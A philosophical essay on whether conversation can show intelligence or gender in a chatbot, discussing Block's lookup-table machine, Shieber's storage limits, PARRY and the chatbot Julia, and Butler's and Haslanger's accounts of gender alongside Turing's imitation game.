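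Jones can't play a good move unless a grandmaster is playing at the same time, and a two-way radio gives sensible answers only because a person at the other end hears the questions. But nobody hears a judge's questions to the Aunt Bertha machine, and its programmers may all have died. So the machine itself, unlike the radio, has the capacity that the definition requires.

In a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as stupid if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident. The basic trouble, for him, is its elementary processing. The fact that other people first thought of its replies explains only why they look intelligent.

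By the principle about echoes, Julia's jokes are evidence of Mauldin's wit. Its statements about its sex are stranger, because their source isn't a person they describe. Jones's moves show somebody's real skill at chess, and a tape of the real Aunt Bertha's answers would include her true statement that she is a woman. But when Julia said "I'm female", it was repeating a line Mauldin had made up for a character, not a woman's statement about herself.

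### Why Martians pass

Psychologism can look like prejudice in favour of brains like ours. Block tries to remove this suspicion with a story about Martians. People meet them, learn their language, trade with them, enjoy their films and publish in their journals. Psychologists from both planets then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. The difference is like that between two machines that draw conclusions from English sentences, one by reasoning in English and the other by first translating everything into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that Martians had never been intelligent.

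Block can say this because psychologism, as he defends it, only rules things out. It is the claim that at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour, however good the behaviour looks, and it leaves open how many kinds can. Asked what the Aunt Bertha machine lacks, he answers that its processing isn't rich enough, and admits that he would like to be able to say more. He compares himself to someone who hears a definition of life under which paper clips are alive, and who can reject it without having a better one.

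This is a fair way to refute a definition, but it gives little help to someone inspecting a program. An inspector who finds a table of whole conversations knows what to conclude, but for anything more complicated the only criterion is "richness", with no way to tell how much is enough.

### Could anyone build it?

An obvious objection is that the machine is too big to exist. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and Block arbitrarily assumes that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation takes 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark, but it still has about 10^750 branches if half of the sentences are the judge's.

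McDermott roughly estimates that a judge could type about 3.3 × 10^367 different messages at each turn, assuming messages of up to 500 characters made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words. For 50 turns, McDermott gives a tree of about 10^17,500 positions, though multiplying the exponent by 50 gives a number above 10^18,000.

Block replies that none of this matters, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only needs to be logically possible. If intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly, then nothing could have that capacity and lack intelligence in any universe that can be coherently described. One imaginary counterexample is enough to refute the claim, just as one imaginary bachelor with a wife would refute the definition of a bachelor as an unmarried man. Block also suggests that a universe with infinitely divisible matter might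 have room for the tapes, and that a smaller machine might be enough if it only had to converse as well as most people do when they are bored.

Shieber accepts the logical point but argues that it has no practical importance, on the added assumption that the machine has to fit into the physical universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculates how long a test such a machine could pass. Speech at 200 words a minute, with about 5 bits of information in a word, carries 16.7 bits a second. A table that covers every conversation of t seconds therefore needs roughly 2^(16.7t) entries, and each extra second makes it about 100,000 times as large. A machine that stores N bits can therefore pass a test of at most log₂(N)/16.7 seconds.

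Because of the logarithm, even an enormous store could handle only a short conversation. Shieber first allows one bit for every cube whose sides are one Planck length, roughly 10^-35 metres. A store the size of the universe could then handle about 37 seconds of talk. But even at the speed of light, a reply from its far side would take billions of years to arrive, and accounting for this delay lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. Some physicists think that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area and not its volume, which would lower the limit to 18 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in each cubic centimetre could handle 5.6 seconds, or fewer than twenty words. Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the result as "no more than a few seconds", which describes that machine better than the theoretical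 limit.

The calculation addresses the worry about evidence that most readers take from Block, that a program that talks well might just be reciting. If Shieber is right, anyone who has had a varied conversation of about a minute with a program, on topics nobody could have predicted, can be sure that it does not have every conversation stored. The calculation does not affect Block's case against the constitutive claim, since he never said that anyone could build the machine.

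But the judge can't be sure of much more than that. Real programs that recite cover only the likely conversations and use tricks for the rest, and Julia needed only an ordinary workstation to do this. The calculation also doesn't rule out other machines that Block describes, such as a robot whose computer predicts what a certain man would say by calculating the state of every neuron in his brain. This needs no table that grows with the length of the conversation. Block suspects that such a robot would only calculate the man's thoughts, not have them, but he concedes that he hasn't properly argued for this. Few people will find it as obvious as they do in the case of the tapes.

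Dennett had suggested to Block that the definition could be repaired by requiring the machine to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, meaning without the work multiplying at every step. Block answered that making this repair already means accepting psychologism, because the new definition includes a condition on how the machine produces its replies. Shieber adds a similar condition, that the machine must not need storage that grows exponentially, and he admits that it concerns the inside of the machine. Block thinks conduct can't settle whether a system meets such a condition, but Shieber thinks a minute of conversation settles it, given what physicists know about storage.

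### Does the table really have no mind?

McDermott disputes a premise of the argument that almost everyone accepts, that a machine that looks up its replies would have no thoughts. He thinks people believe this because they imagine a clerk copying answers out of a huge book without understanding them. But ordinary computers constantly look things up in tables to decide which instruction to carry out next, and nobody judges a program by what a person doing that job would understand.

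McDermott's positive argument starts from a program that he thinks nobody can rule out, a working model of Aunt Bertha's mind. The program reads the judge's message, updates its store of beliefs, replies and repeats. Programmers often speed up a loop like this by "unrolling" it, which means writing out several rounds in sequence so that the computer has fewer decisions to make. Because the test lasts only an hour and a judge can type only a finite number of things in that time, an automatic procedure could in principle unroll the whole program into a list that gives a reply to every possible sequence of messages from the judge. This list is the same as Block's table. Every step preserves what the program does, and McDermott can find no step at which it would stop being intelligent. He concludes that if the model had beliefs, the table does too.

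The table might then believe it was a woman. McDermott says a program that passed as Aunt Bertha would need "delusional beliefs" about its appearance to answer a judge who asked how tall it was. On this view, the table's statement that it is a woman could be sincere, though false if it is about a body.

If this argument worked, it would rescue the constitutive claim from its best-known counterexample. It would show that a lookup table is not a case of conduct without a mind, which is a stronger claim than that such a table is unlikely to exist.

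The weak point is the reasoning from small steps. A student might replace calculation with memorized answers, one multiplication at a time. Her results stay the same and no single replacement ends her calculating, but by the end she is only remembering. The unrolling is also doubtful because filling in the replies requires finding out what the model would say in every possible conversation, which looks very much like running the model. McDermott himself rules out tables recorded by actors because these only transmit the actors' thoughts after a delay. If the model has thoughts, a table compiled from it seems to transmit them in the same way.

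McDermott argues more convincingly that a tree of conversations doesn't show how a machine gets from one point in a conversation to the next. Any computer that runs for an hour passes through a finite number of states, so someone could draw all its possible conversations as a tree, whether it looked up its replies or reasoned about them. This is a good reason not to dismiss a program because its behaviour would fit in a table, but it also supports Block's view that what counts is how the machine produces its replies.

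### Is the fault in what the machine says?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine isn't intelligent but disagrees about why. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is at fault, not its internal processes, so the example actually supports a form of behaviourism. He follows Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. His argument defends the constitutive claim, because a machine whose conduct is defective is not an example of perfect conduct without intelligence.

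It is hard to say what is wrong with the conduct of a machine that always replies sensibly. One possible fault is that it can't talk about this morning's news, because its programmers finished work before then. Block replies that the programmers could model it on someone like Robinson Crusoe, who has heard no news for years and is no less intelligent for it. Another possible fault is that the machine has nothing to say after the hour it was programmed for. Block answers that people stop too, and that nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. A critic who says that people could go on indefinitely if not for boredom, failing memory and death is describing mechanisms in the mind, which a behaviourist isn't supposed to need.

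A third suggestion is that using language involves more than exchanging sentences. Someone who knows the word "bread" can fetch some, and a machine with only a keyboard can't. Block replies that a robot with eyes like film cameras would receive only a finite number of pictures in a given time, so its programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for every sequence of pictures, as they did for sentences. If that is coherent, the robot would fetch the bread. Ben-Yami's objection is therefore strong against a machine that only types but harder to sustain against the robot.

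### PARRY and the silent typewriter

Around the time philosophers were working out these arguments, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby was using conversations to test a theory about what goes on inside people. His program PARRY imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. It had a conversational strategy and a crude model of the patient's beliefs, in which it could accept, reject or stay neutral about an idea. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) presented PARRY as a simulation of paranoid processes, meant to resemble patients in how it produced its replies as well as in the replies themselves.

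Colby and Hilf (1972), in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, asked whether experts could tell the program from real patients. The judges read only typed transcripts of interviews conducted by teletype, and they could not reliably tell which was which. In Turing's game, by contrast, the judge chooses the questions and can follow up a suspicious answer.

Weizenbaum responded with a parody. He suggested that, by the same standard, an electric typewriter that did nothing when people typed to it would be an excellent model of an autistic child who does not respond. Experts would be unable to tell the typewriter's transcript from the child's, but nobody would have learned anything about autism.

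The joke works because silence has many possible causes. Matching transcripts are evidence of matching processes only if other processes would have been unlikely to produce the same words. PARRY's transcripts contained far more than silence, so they were better evidence than the typewriter's. But paranoia was still a convenient choice, because a suspicious patient may refuse to answer or abruptly change the subject, and a program that has failed to understand a question can do the same. ELIZA's role as a therapist also helped hide its ignorance, since a therapist who hears a story about a boat and says "Tell me more about boats" doesn't seem ignorant of boats. Julia's "Can't you tell?" was a good reply to a question about its sex because it would suit a woman, a man or a program that had no answer ready.

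Weizenbaum aimed his parody at an evidential claim and a practical one. Colby's judges could have been right to find the transcripts alike even if PARRY worked nothing like a patient.

### Testing conduct to find out about processes

In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, the philosopher Constant Bonard (2024) agrees with Block that inner processes matter, but thinks that well-designed tests of behaviour can reveal them. This is how psychologists study people, whose brains they mostly can't read either.

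The method begins with a theory of which mental capacities an activity requires. For communication, Bonard uses the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who thought that communicating means openly intending someone to believe something and having them recognize that intention. Someone who secretly leaves Merel's handkerchief at a murder scene may make a detective suspect Merel, but they don't communicate with the detective in Grice's sense, as they would by theatrically throwing it down in front of the detective. Researchers then find or devise tests for these capacities and give the tests to the program. If it does as well as people do, that is evidence that it can communicate.

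One such capacity is keeping track of what other people believe. In a standard test, Sally puts her candy in a box and leaves the room, and someone moves it to a basket. Asked where Sally will look when she comes back, young children often choose the basket, because they don't account for her false belief. Another capacity is understanding what people mean beyond what their words say. If Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party and Pauline answers that he forgot his wallet, Adrien can work out that Joe didn't bring any.

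Programs can pass tests like these for the wrong reasons. Bonard mentions an image classifier that seems to recognize cows but fails when the cow isn't standing on grass. He also mentions the language model BERT, which did well on a standard test of language understanding by relying on keywords that happened to go with the right answers, until researchers slightly changed the wording. In both cases, the researchers learned something about how the system worked from its outputs alone, by changing a detail that should have made no difference. A teacher does the same by asking for thirteen times seventeen after a pupil has recited the times table up to twelve.

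Block's machine is a harder case, since its tapes would include the right reply to every version of the story about Sally. Bonard admits this and answers that we need finer-grained tests of what happens between the question and the reply, such as measuring response times or comparing activity in an artificial network with activity in a brain. He counts all of this as behaviour in a broad sense. But someone who records the activity inside a network is no longer judging it by what it says and does. The middle view then becomes a form of the code inspection that Block asked for.

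Bonard's proposal is more useful than this suggests for programs that could exist. Shieber's calculation rules out the complete lookup table, and the remaining systems have gaps that a careful tester can hope to find. Bonard also argues that finding these gaps may be easier than interpreting the networks behind newer chatbots. Whether those networks amount to enormous lookup tables has to be settled by inspecting them.

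The method depends on a theory of what to test for. Grice supplied one for communication, and a theory of agency could specify which beliefs and aims a program would need. But there is no agreed list of the mental capacities that make someone a woman, and any ability to talk or reason that a tester might list is one that men have too. A test for gender identity would have to distinguish a program that had a sense of its own gender from one that had only learned what people with such a sense say.

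## The view that gender lies in performance, and its rivals

The American philosopher Judith Butler (1988), in *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution*, argued that what people do and how others respond produces their gender, and that there is nothing further inside them for the behaviour to match. Anyone who tests a program for a sense of its own gender assumes the reverse, that people have such a sense and their behaviour expresses it. Someone who accepts Butler's view would examine a chatbot's words and people's reactions to them, and would have no reason to look inside the chatbot for its real gender.

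### Gender as repeated acts

Butler starts from Simone de Beauvoir's remark that one is not born a woman but becomes one. Beauvoir distinguished being female, a matter of biology, from being a woman, which means shaping one's body and conduct to fit a particular society's idea of women. Butler argues that gender is an identity that comes about "through a stylized repetition of acts", and that the repetition creates the impression that a gendered self was there all along. Both the performers and their audience come to believe in this self. Most people, Butler thinks, instead imagine that each person has a gender inside them, like a temperament, and that clothes, gestures and voice express it.

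Butler calls this view performativity. Philosophers of language call an utterance performative if it brings about what it mentions, as when someone promises by saying "I promise". On Butler's view, gendered acts make up a person's identity rather than express an inner one. An observer therefore has no separate identity to compare the acts with in order to call them true or false, and Butler concludes that genders "can be neither true nor false".

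Butler compares gender to a script that outlasts the actors who use it, so people don't simply choose a new gender each day. Actors can interpret their parts, but they join a play that is already running, and other people punish those who get it wrong. A cross-dressed performer in a theatre may get applause, because the audience can tell itself that this is only an act. On a bus, where nothing marks the behaviour as an act, the same person may meet with fear, rage or even violence. Butler argues that this person's gender is as real as that of anyone whose conduct meets expectations, even if the other passengers may want to say that this is "really" a man.

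The mud was more like Butler's bus than Butler's theatre, because Julia appeared among the other characters and nothing on the screen marked it as an act. Mauldin told *Time* that one man pursued Julia for 13 days and took its brush-offs for coyness. Julia said it was female and fended off the same advances as the other female characters, and players had only text to judge any of them by. A player who accepted a stranger as a woman on this basis, but not Julia, would have needed a reason for the difference, and on Butler's view a hidden inner gender can't be that reason.

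Butler's view also removes an obstacle to settling a speaker's gender by conversation. The verdict depends on the judge's ideas about women, which are a source of error if gender is an inner fact. But if Butler is right, shared ideas of this kind are part of what makes anyone a woman.

Butler writes mainly about bodies, but people can also perform gender in text, which was all Julia had. Hall (1996) studied SAPPHO, a separatist discussion list for women with up to 400 subscribers. Its members together developed a female way of writing, in opposition to the harassment they met elsewhere on the net. Hall found that people exaggerated gender online, although some feminists had hoped they would leave it behind with their bodies.

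### Whose performance is it?

Mauldin wrote Julia's lines, a computer selected them, and players took them for a woman's. Mark Marino, who studies electronic literature, treats such performances as joint work. His dissertation, *I, Chatbot*, is about the performativity of gender and race in chatbots, which it presents as a model of how people build identities together over networks. In *The Racial Formation of Chatbots*, Marino (2014) calls a chatbot a "conversational actor network", meaning the people and machines linked by an exchange of words. When users treat the whole network as one person, they project onto it everything they expect a person to have, including a gender.

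Marino's main example is A.N.A.C.A.O.N.A., a chatbot that the anthropologist Maximilian Forte built to answer questions about the indigenous peoples of the Caribbean. Forte named it after a Taíno queen and gave it an animated face. When he asked whether it was Amerindian, it replied that it was a robot. People judged it as a representative of the Taíno despite this answer, and its face caused so much anger that Forte took it off the web.

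The designer's intentions don't decide this either. In 2005, Marino surveyed chatbot designers. Those who preferred text-only programs said by four to one that they had given theirs no particular race, while those who preferred programs with a visible face or body said by two to one that they had. Marino thinks the text-only programs, including Julia, have a race anyway, because readers tend to hear middle-class English as the speech of people in general. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could have a gender that isn't stated anywhere in its code.

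The performance view has a problem if the audience alone decides a thing's gender. Marino (2017) remarks in *Machine Dreams*, a post to a mailing list, that people assign genders to their cars. If being called "she" were enough, a car could be a woman. The view is plausible only if the thing also does something that people recognize as gendered. *A Cracked Mirror* (2026) investigates the empirical question of how people perceive such performances by language models.

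Edwards, Clark and Perrone (2021), in *LGBTQ-AI?*, interviewed five chatbots about gender and sexuality. Facebook's BlenderBot described its gender as "male, female, and a little bit of both". GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, produced the sentence "I am agender", and its predecessor GPT-2 described itself as "very comfortable" with the label "trans masculine". Kuki, which follows rules written by its developer, asked to change the subject. Edwards and colleagues suggest that the program and the user create a temporary identity together in each conversation.

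This fits Marino's account better than Butler's, in which an identity builds up through repetition. One interview can't show whether GPT-3 would have given the same answer the next day. Once Julia had given an answer, it kept giving the same one, so by Butler's standard Julia may have had a stronger claim to a gender than GPT-3, although it was a far simpler program.

Users of Replika, a companion app, deliberately train their chatbots to play a role, so what the chatbots say is partly the users' work. *Ideal technologies, ideal women* examines Reddit discussions among people who use the app as a romantic partner, and shows how their ideas about gender influence how they think about this training.

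If people make these performances together, they can also be responsible for what is wrong with them. Zdenek criticizes Julia's stereotyped lines for using an insulting picture of women to excuse the program's failures in conversation. Scripted programs often fail to follow what a user is saying. After a line such as "I have PMS today", the user can attribute an odd or rude reply to a woman's mood rather than to the program's failure to understand. This works only if the user already finds it natural for a woman to stop making sense for a couple of days a month. PARRY's paranoia excused its lapses in much the same way.

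People who hold the performance view should take this criticism most seriously. Other views imply that Julia's lines misdescribe women without changing what women are. On Butler's view, what people repeatedly do and accept as womanly helps to make women what they are, so every player who laughed and overlooked the lapse gave the stereotype a little more support.

### What language models have to perform with

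Anyone with access to Julia's script could have found Mauldin's ideas about women in it. The ideas about gender in a language model come from its training text. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) used Butler's work to design a way of measuring them. They tested 16 models, ranging in size from a version of T5 with 60.5 million weights to a version of Llama with 70.6 billion. They studied how the models represent people's gender and did not ask any model about its own.

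Hafner and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and calculated the probability it assigned to each of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". They used ten beginnings, five with typically male characteristics and five with typically female ones. As a baseline, they also calculated the probabilities of 47 unrelated nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse".

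For every model and every beginning, the most probable of the seven endings was "a man" or "a woman". The largest Llama model and Mistral's Mixtral gave the conventional answer all ten times. The largest T5 model consistently gave the other five endings a lower probability than a typical unrelated noun, which suggests that it had hardly learned that these words describe people.

Hafner and colleagues also gave each model a score, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities of conventional pairings, such as testosterone with "a man", with those of all the other pairings. It rose from 0.42 for the smallest model to 3.22 for Mixtral. Larger models generally scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.89. (The formula as printed adds up six unconventional pairings for each conventional one, so even a model that found all of them equally likely would score well above zero. The reported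 scores look too small to have come from it, and Hafner and colleagues presumably compared averages.)

A second test used sentences that began with words such as "The person who is nonbinary has" and ended with one of 110 illnesses. The terms for transgender and gender-diverse people shifted the probabilities towards mental illnesses and away from physical ones, compared with the same sentences about "a man".

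These were pre-trained models that developers had not yet turned into chatbots, and further training can change a model's likely output. Part of the effect may also arise because words such as "genderfluid" are rare in any context. The results still matter on Butler's view, because a model's probabilities are its tendencies to repeat some ways of talking about gender and omit others. Hafner and colleagues argue that models may in this way reinforce the idea that there are two genders, fixed by the body.

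The audit also shows how looking past the outputs can help someone who holds the performance view. The probabilities immediately show a tendency that a user might need thousands of conversations to notice. Fan's *Reverse Engineering the Gendered Design of Amazon's Alexa* similarly uses the published parts of Alexa's code to show how the assistant's design mirrors work that society has traditionally given to women. Both studies examine how the performance comes about and what else it is likely to contain, rather than looking for a gender behind it.

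### A part with nobody to play it

A natural objection is that a performance needs a performer and Julia was nobody. Butler can answer part of this. An actor exists before playing Hamlet, but Butler denies that a gendered self exists before its acts. Butler's later work separates performance, which requires a performer, from performativity, which does not. So if the objection is that Julia had no gendered self before producing her lines, Butler would reply that people have no gendered self before their acts either.

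The rest of the objection is harder to answer. In the 1988 essay, Butler argues that the script needs individual actors to make it real again, and that the body is not a "lifeless recipient" on which culture writes its codes. People take up the part, interpret it and come to believe in it. Julia was close to being a lifeless recipient. Mauldin put lines in and the program gave them back. It could not come to think of itself as a woman, get tired of the part or play it as a joke. A language model can vary its lines and produce a parody on request, so it differs less sharply from a human actor. But it remains unclear whether a language model is a subject that can believe anything.

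Julia also had nothing to lose. Butler describes gender as an accomplishment compelled by "social sanction and taboo", and *Judith Butler on Gender Performativity* (Kakoliris, 2025) likewise places the repeated performances within a framework that regulates them. The person on the bus may get hurt, but if Julia had announced that it was a man, some players might have made fun of it and it would have gone on giving directions as before.

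A defender could say that social pressure shaped the program indirectly. Mauldin wrote lines that he expected players to accept from a woman, and he had good reason to drop any that didn't work. People's ratings shape a language model in a similar way during training. So approval and disapproval help explain why the program talks as it does, just as they help explain how people talk.

But Butler uses sanctions to explain why people keep performing gender, as well as the form the performance takes. Butler calls gender a "strategy of survival" that people keep up under duress, and only someone who can be harmed can be under duress. As far as anyone knows, a low rating changes a model without harming it.

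The performance view therefore supports only the conclusion that Julia took part in producing gender, since players could pick up ideas from it about what women are like, much as they could from a film. It does not establish whether Julia had a gender in the way the players did. Butler says the essay does not offer a comprehensive theory of what gender is. Anyone who extends the view to chatbots needs their own argument for leaving out the performer's belief and risk.

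### Bodies, identities and social positions

The main rival accounts set conditions that a talking program might fail to meet however well it performed. The simplest defines a woman as an adult human being with a female body. Scholars disagree about whether anatomy, chromosomes or hormones make a body female, but Julia would not qualify under any of these criteria. Conversation is poor evidence of a speaker's sex, because people of either sex can type the same sentences. An investigator who traces the words to a program can conclude, without reading its code, that it is not a woman on this account.

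On a second account, gender is a matter of identity. Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, notes that theorists use "gender identity" for a person's experience of having a sexed body, or for a broad psychological orientation to the world. A program could have the first only if it had experiences, and its experience of having a body would be mistaken. The second requires less, since an orientation might be a lasting pattern in how a system interprets events and chooses what to do, one in which it counts itself among women.

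Long and varied conversations could provide some evidence of such a pattern. Code could provide evidence against it, for example by showing that the words "I'm female" came from a stored reply and that nothing else in the program depended on them. To find evidence for it in the code, an inspector would need to show that the system represents itself as a woman and uses this representation when dealing with other subjects. Even then, someone who thinks an identity has to be felt would want to know whether the system feels anything.

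Haslanger's own account defines gender by social position. She asks what the concept of a woman should do for people who want to fight injustice, rather than what people ordinarily mean by "woman". On her proposed definition, someone is a woman if three conditions hold. First, people regularly observe or imagine that the person has bodily features they take as signs of a female's role in reproduction. Second, the society's dominant beliefs mark people with these features as suited to positions that are in fact subordinate. Third, meeting the first two conditions plays a part in keeping the person subordinate in at least one respect, such as income or legal rights. Haslanger accepts that someone can therefore be a woman without acting like one, feeling like one or even having a female body.

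Julia came close to meeting Haslanger's definition of a woman. Players who took it for a person could easily imagine a woman at a keyboard, and the definition includes imagined features. They then treated it as they treated other female characters. Haslanger also defines what it is to "function as a woman" in a particular context, and a man who played a female character in a mud for an evening might have met that definition there.

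The third condition is the obstacle for Julia. Haslanger understands subordination as oppression, which includes exploitation, powerlessness and systematic violence. If Julia had no interests, nobody could oppress it, even with rude messages. Haslanger's purpose also gives no reason to broaden the definition, because men's harassment of Julia can be explained by the fact that they treated it as they treated women.

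| Account | What would make Julia a woman | Could its outputs show this? | Could its code show this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (Butler) | Repeated acts that people recognize as a woman's | Yes, together with people's responses | It could help predict the acts |
| Bodily sex | A female human body | No | It need only show that Julia is a program, which rules this out |
| Gender identity | A sense of itself as a woman | Weakly, over many varied conversations | It could count against this more easily than for it |
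| Social position (Haslanger) | Subordination because of features that people see or imagine as female | Only what people were reacting to | No, because the evidence lies in how people treat Julia and whether that can harm it |

Haslanger's account has a serious problem when applied to people. It excludes those who identify as women but whom society doesn't perceive as women, as The Ethics Centre's *Big Thinker Sally Haslanger* explains. Jenkins, in *Gender Identity and the Concept of Woman*, also treats this marginalization of trans people as a problem for the proposal. Anyone persuaded by this objection has a reason to give more weight to identity and less to onlookers' opinions. That would weaken Julia's case, because those opinions were its strongest support.

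### The man who passes as a woman

Turing's parlour game has three players: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex. C sends typed questions to the other two and has to say which is the woman. The woman tries to help C, and the man tries to mislead them. If C asks about his hair, the man might answer that it is shingled (a short women's style) and that the longest strands are about nine inches. Turing then asks what will happen when a machine takes the part of A.

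A man who wins the imitation game has not become a woman. In *Computing Machinery and Sexual Difference*, Kind points out that we should conclude only that he is good at pretending, and asks why we should conclude more about a machine that wins. She thinks the comparison with sex has encouraged philosophers to see the machine as a pretender from the start. She concedes that any imitation game would raise some suspicion of this kind, but argues that the focus on sex led people to think of imitation games in the first place.

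In a note, Kind suggests why so many discussions of the Turing test leave out the man and the woman. People can plausibly hold that simulating intelligence well enough amounts to being intelligent without accepting the implausible claim that simulating a woman amounts to being one. If so, the man's success at imitating a woman proves nothing about machines. Block would deny that simulation is enough for intelligence, but he can argue from the Aunt Bertha machine and doesn't need the example of the man.

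Butler's view doesn't have to imply that the winner became a woman for the length of the game. An hour of typing is not the sustained repetition that Butler describes. Everyone in the parlour also knows that one of the players is putting on an act, as a theatre audience would but passengers on a bus might not.

Kind also objects to the comparison because, she argues, the game led philosophers to think of intelligence as people in 1950 thought of sex, as fixed and having exactly two values. Researchers who study gorillas and parrots, however, ask how much intelligence an animal has, and expect the amount to change with teaching.

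She also argues that the game rewards superficial signs. A woman who is five foot ten, has very short hair and drives racing cars may lose by telling the truth, while a man who keeps to the stereotype wins. Judgments of gender from a transcript would therefore be biased against women who don't fit the judge's idea of a woman, and in favour of any program whose author shares that idea.

On the usual reading of Turing's text, the machine has to pass as a human being. A minority of philosophers think it takes over the man's task unchanged and has to pass as a woman. Kind sees stronger textual support for the usual reading, because Turing later assumes that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, finds four pairings in Turing's paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine,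 and machine and man. He takes them as variations within a thought experiment and doubts that Turing meant to set the rules for one decisive test.

Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, also offers a historical explanation for why Turing's game involved gender. In the 1949 lecture in which he demanded a sonnet from the machine, Jefferson said that sex hormones produce peculiarities of behaviour, and that a real tortoise would find a mechanical one "a disappointing mate". Gonçalves argues that Turing answered by describing a game in which a player without the relevant hormones learns to behave as a woman would. Turing was gay, and Gonçalves thinks he must have been sure that hormones do not determine such behaviour.

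This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Turing's copy of the lecture survives, and the two passages heavily marked in pencil are about the sonnet and Descartes. Even if Gonçalves is right, the game would show only that someone can learn gendered behaviour without the body that supposedly causes it. Butler would agree, and so would most people who think gender is more than behaviour.

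Susan Sterrett, a philosopher of science, thinks the version with the woman is the better test of intelligence. In *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*, Sterrett (2020) returns to a distinction she drew twenty years earlier between two tests in Turing's paper, and argues that this version, the neglected one, has become more relevant since. A man first plays against a woman many times to establish how often he fools the interrogator. The machine then takes his place, and passes if it succeeds as often as he did.

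The scoring offers an answer to the puzzle about pretending. It compares how well the man and the machine impersonate a woman, and nobody infers from success that either of them is one. If the man needs intelligence to pass as a woman, a machine that does it equally well has shown some sign of intelligence too. The interrogator also isn't looking for a machine, so the machine doesn't lose points merely for having a style unlike a human's.

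According to Kind, Sterrett requires a task in which the imitator must reflect critically on what to say. A man posing as a woman will give himself away if he answers a question about his hair out of habit. He has to hold back the answer that comes to him, work out what a woman in his position might say, and check that it fits what he has already said. Someone who passes as a human being by chatting as usual does none of this. Sterrett also discusses how game-based tests can help separate "wise" AI from AI that is merely clever.

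The task probably doesn't demand the same reflection from a language model. The man finds it hard because he has spent his life answering as a man. A model has learned from the writing of both men and women, and changing one word in its system prompt may be enough to switch it from one role to the other. Its developers have usually trained it to answer as an AI assistant, so it may have some habits to suppress, but they are not a man's habits. An equal score would show that the model can do what the man does, but not whether it had to reflect as he did.

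## What a program's statements about itself are evidence of

The value of a self-description as evidence depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if it were false. In Turing's parlour game, a man tells the interrogator that he is a woman. The interrogator learns almost nothing from this, because the real woman will say the same. Outside the game, the same statement is usually good evidence. A stranger on the telephone who says she is a woman almost certainly is one, because few people who aren't women would say so.

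### Julia's body and Julia's age

Once Julia had stated its sex, it kept to that answer, but its description of its body changed. It told Foner that it was 5'1" tall and weighed 123 pounds, with frizzy blond hair and dark brown eyes. It told the man who pursued it for 13 days that it was 5'9" and weighed 149 pounds, with platinum blond hair and green eyes. When he asked how it answered so fast, it replied that it had PMS that day, the same line it had given Kozierok to explain why it felt terrible.

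Julia's stated age was correct. In his May 1993 paper, Foner notes that Julia gave its age as 3 years and 4 months, which is accurate to the month for a program that joined the network in January 1990. The program evidently calculated this from a date.

True answers were a handicap in the Loebner contest. When a judge asked Julia its age, it replied that it was 1 year and 10 months old, so Mauldin added a "contest mode". In a test before the next contest, Julia first gave its age as 2 years and 6 months. With contest mode on, it gave 21 years and 6 months, so the mode seems to have added 19 years to the real figure.

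Consistency is therefore a poor guide to which of Julia's statements to believe. Julia gave a different age every month, and outside contests that age was correct. It always gave the same sex, but as far as anyone can tell, that answer depended only on which sentences Mauldin had stored.

### Twenty answers or one

A small calculation shows how repetition can mislead. Suppose a speaker that has a sense of itself as a woman is twice as likely to answer "I am female" as one that does not. Hearing the answer then doubles the odds that the speaker has this sense, so a listener who began with odds of 1 to 1,000 should move to 1 to 500.

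Twenty such answers, each weak evidence on its own, together multiply the odds by 2^20, or about a million. The listener who started at 1,000 to 1 against should now put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in favour.

This multiplication is correct only if the answers are independent, meaning that hearing one answer would not help a listener who already knew whether the hypothesis was true to predict the next. Answers from a stored line aren't independent. A listener who knows that the line is in the script can expect to hear it again whether or not the speaker has any sense of itself. The second answer is equally likely either way, so it multiplies the odds by one, and so do the next eighteen. After all twenty answers, the odds are still 1 to 500, as they were after the first.

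The first answer may be worth nothing either. The factor of two is a ratio:

probability of the answer if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the answer if it is false

Mauldin was writing a female character, and he would have given it this line whether or not the finished program had a sense of anything. Both probabilities are therefore close to one, and so is their ratio, which means the listener's odds should stay at 1 to 1,000 however often Foner asks.

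A listener can learn from Julia's answers that somebody gave the program a female persona and that the persona is stable. Someone who agrees with Butler can also skip the calculation, since on that view repetition is part of what makes a gender rather than a sign of something else.

Anyone who wants evidence of something else should ask questions that the speaker would answer differently depending on whether its self-description is true. A player named Lara did this unintentionally. Julia presented itself to her as a great fan of the Pittsburgh Penguins, an ice hockey team, and she was puzzled that it didn't know what the Stanley Cup was.

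### The gaming problem

A language model can say what the Stanley Cup is because its training text includes a great deal about hockey. That text also includes a lot of first-person writing by women about their lives. Questions that expose a scripted program may therefore fail to expose a language model.

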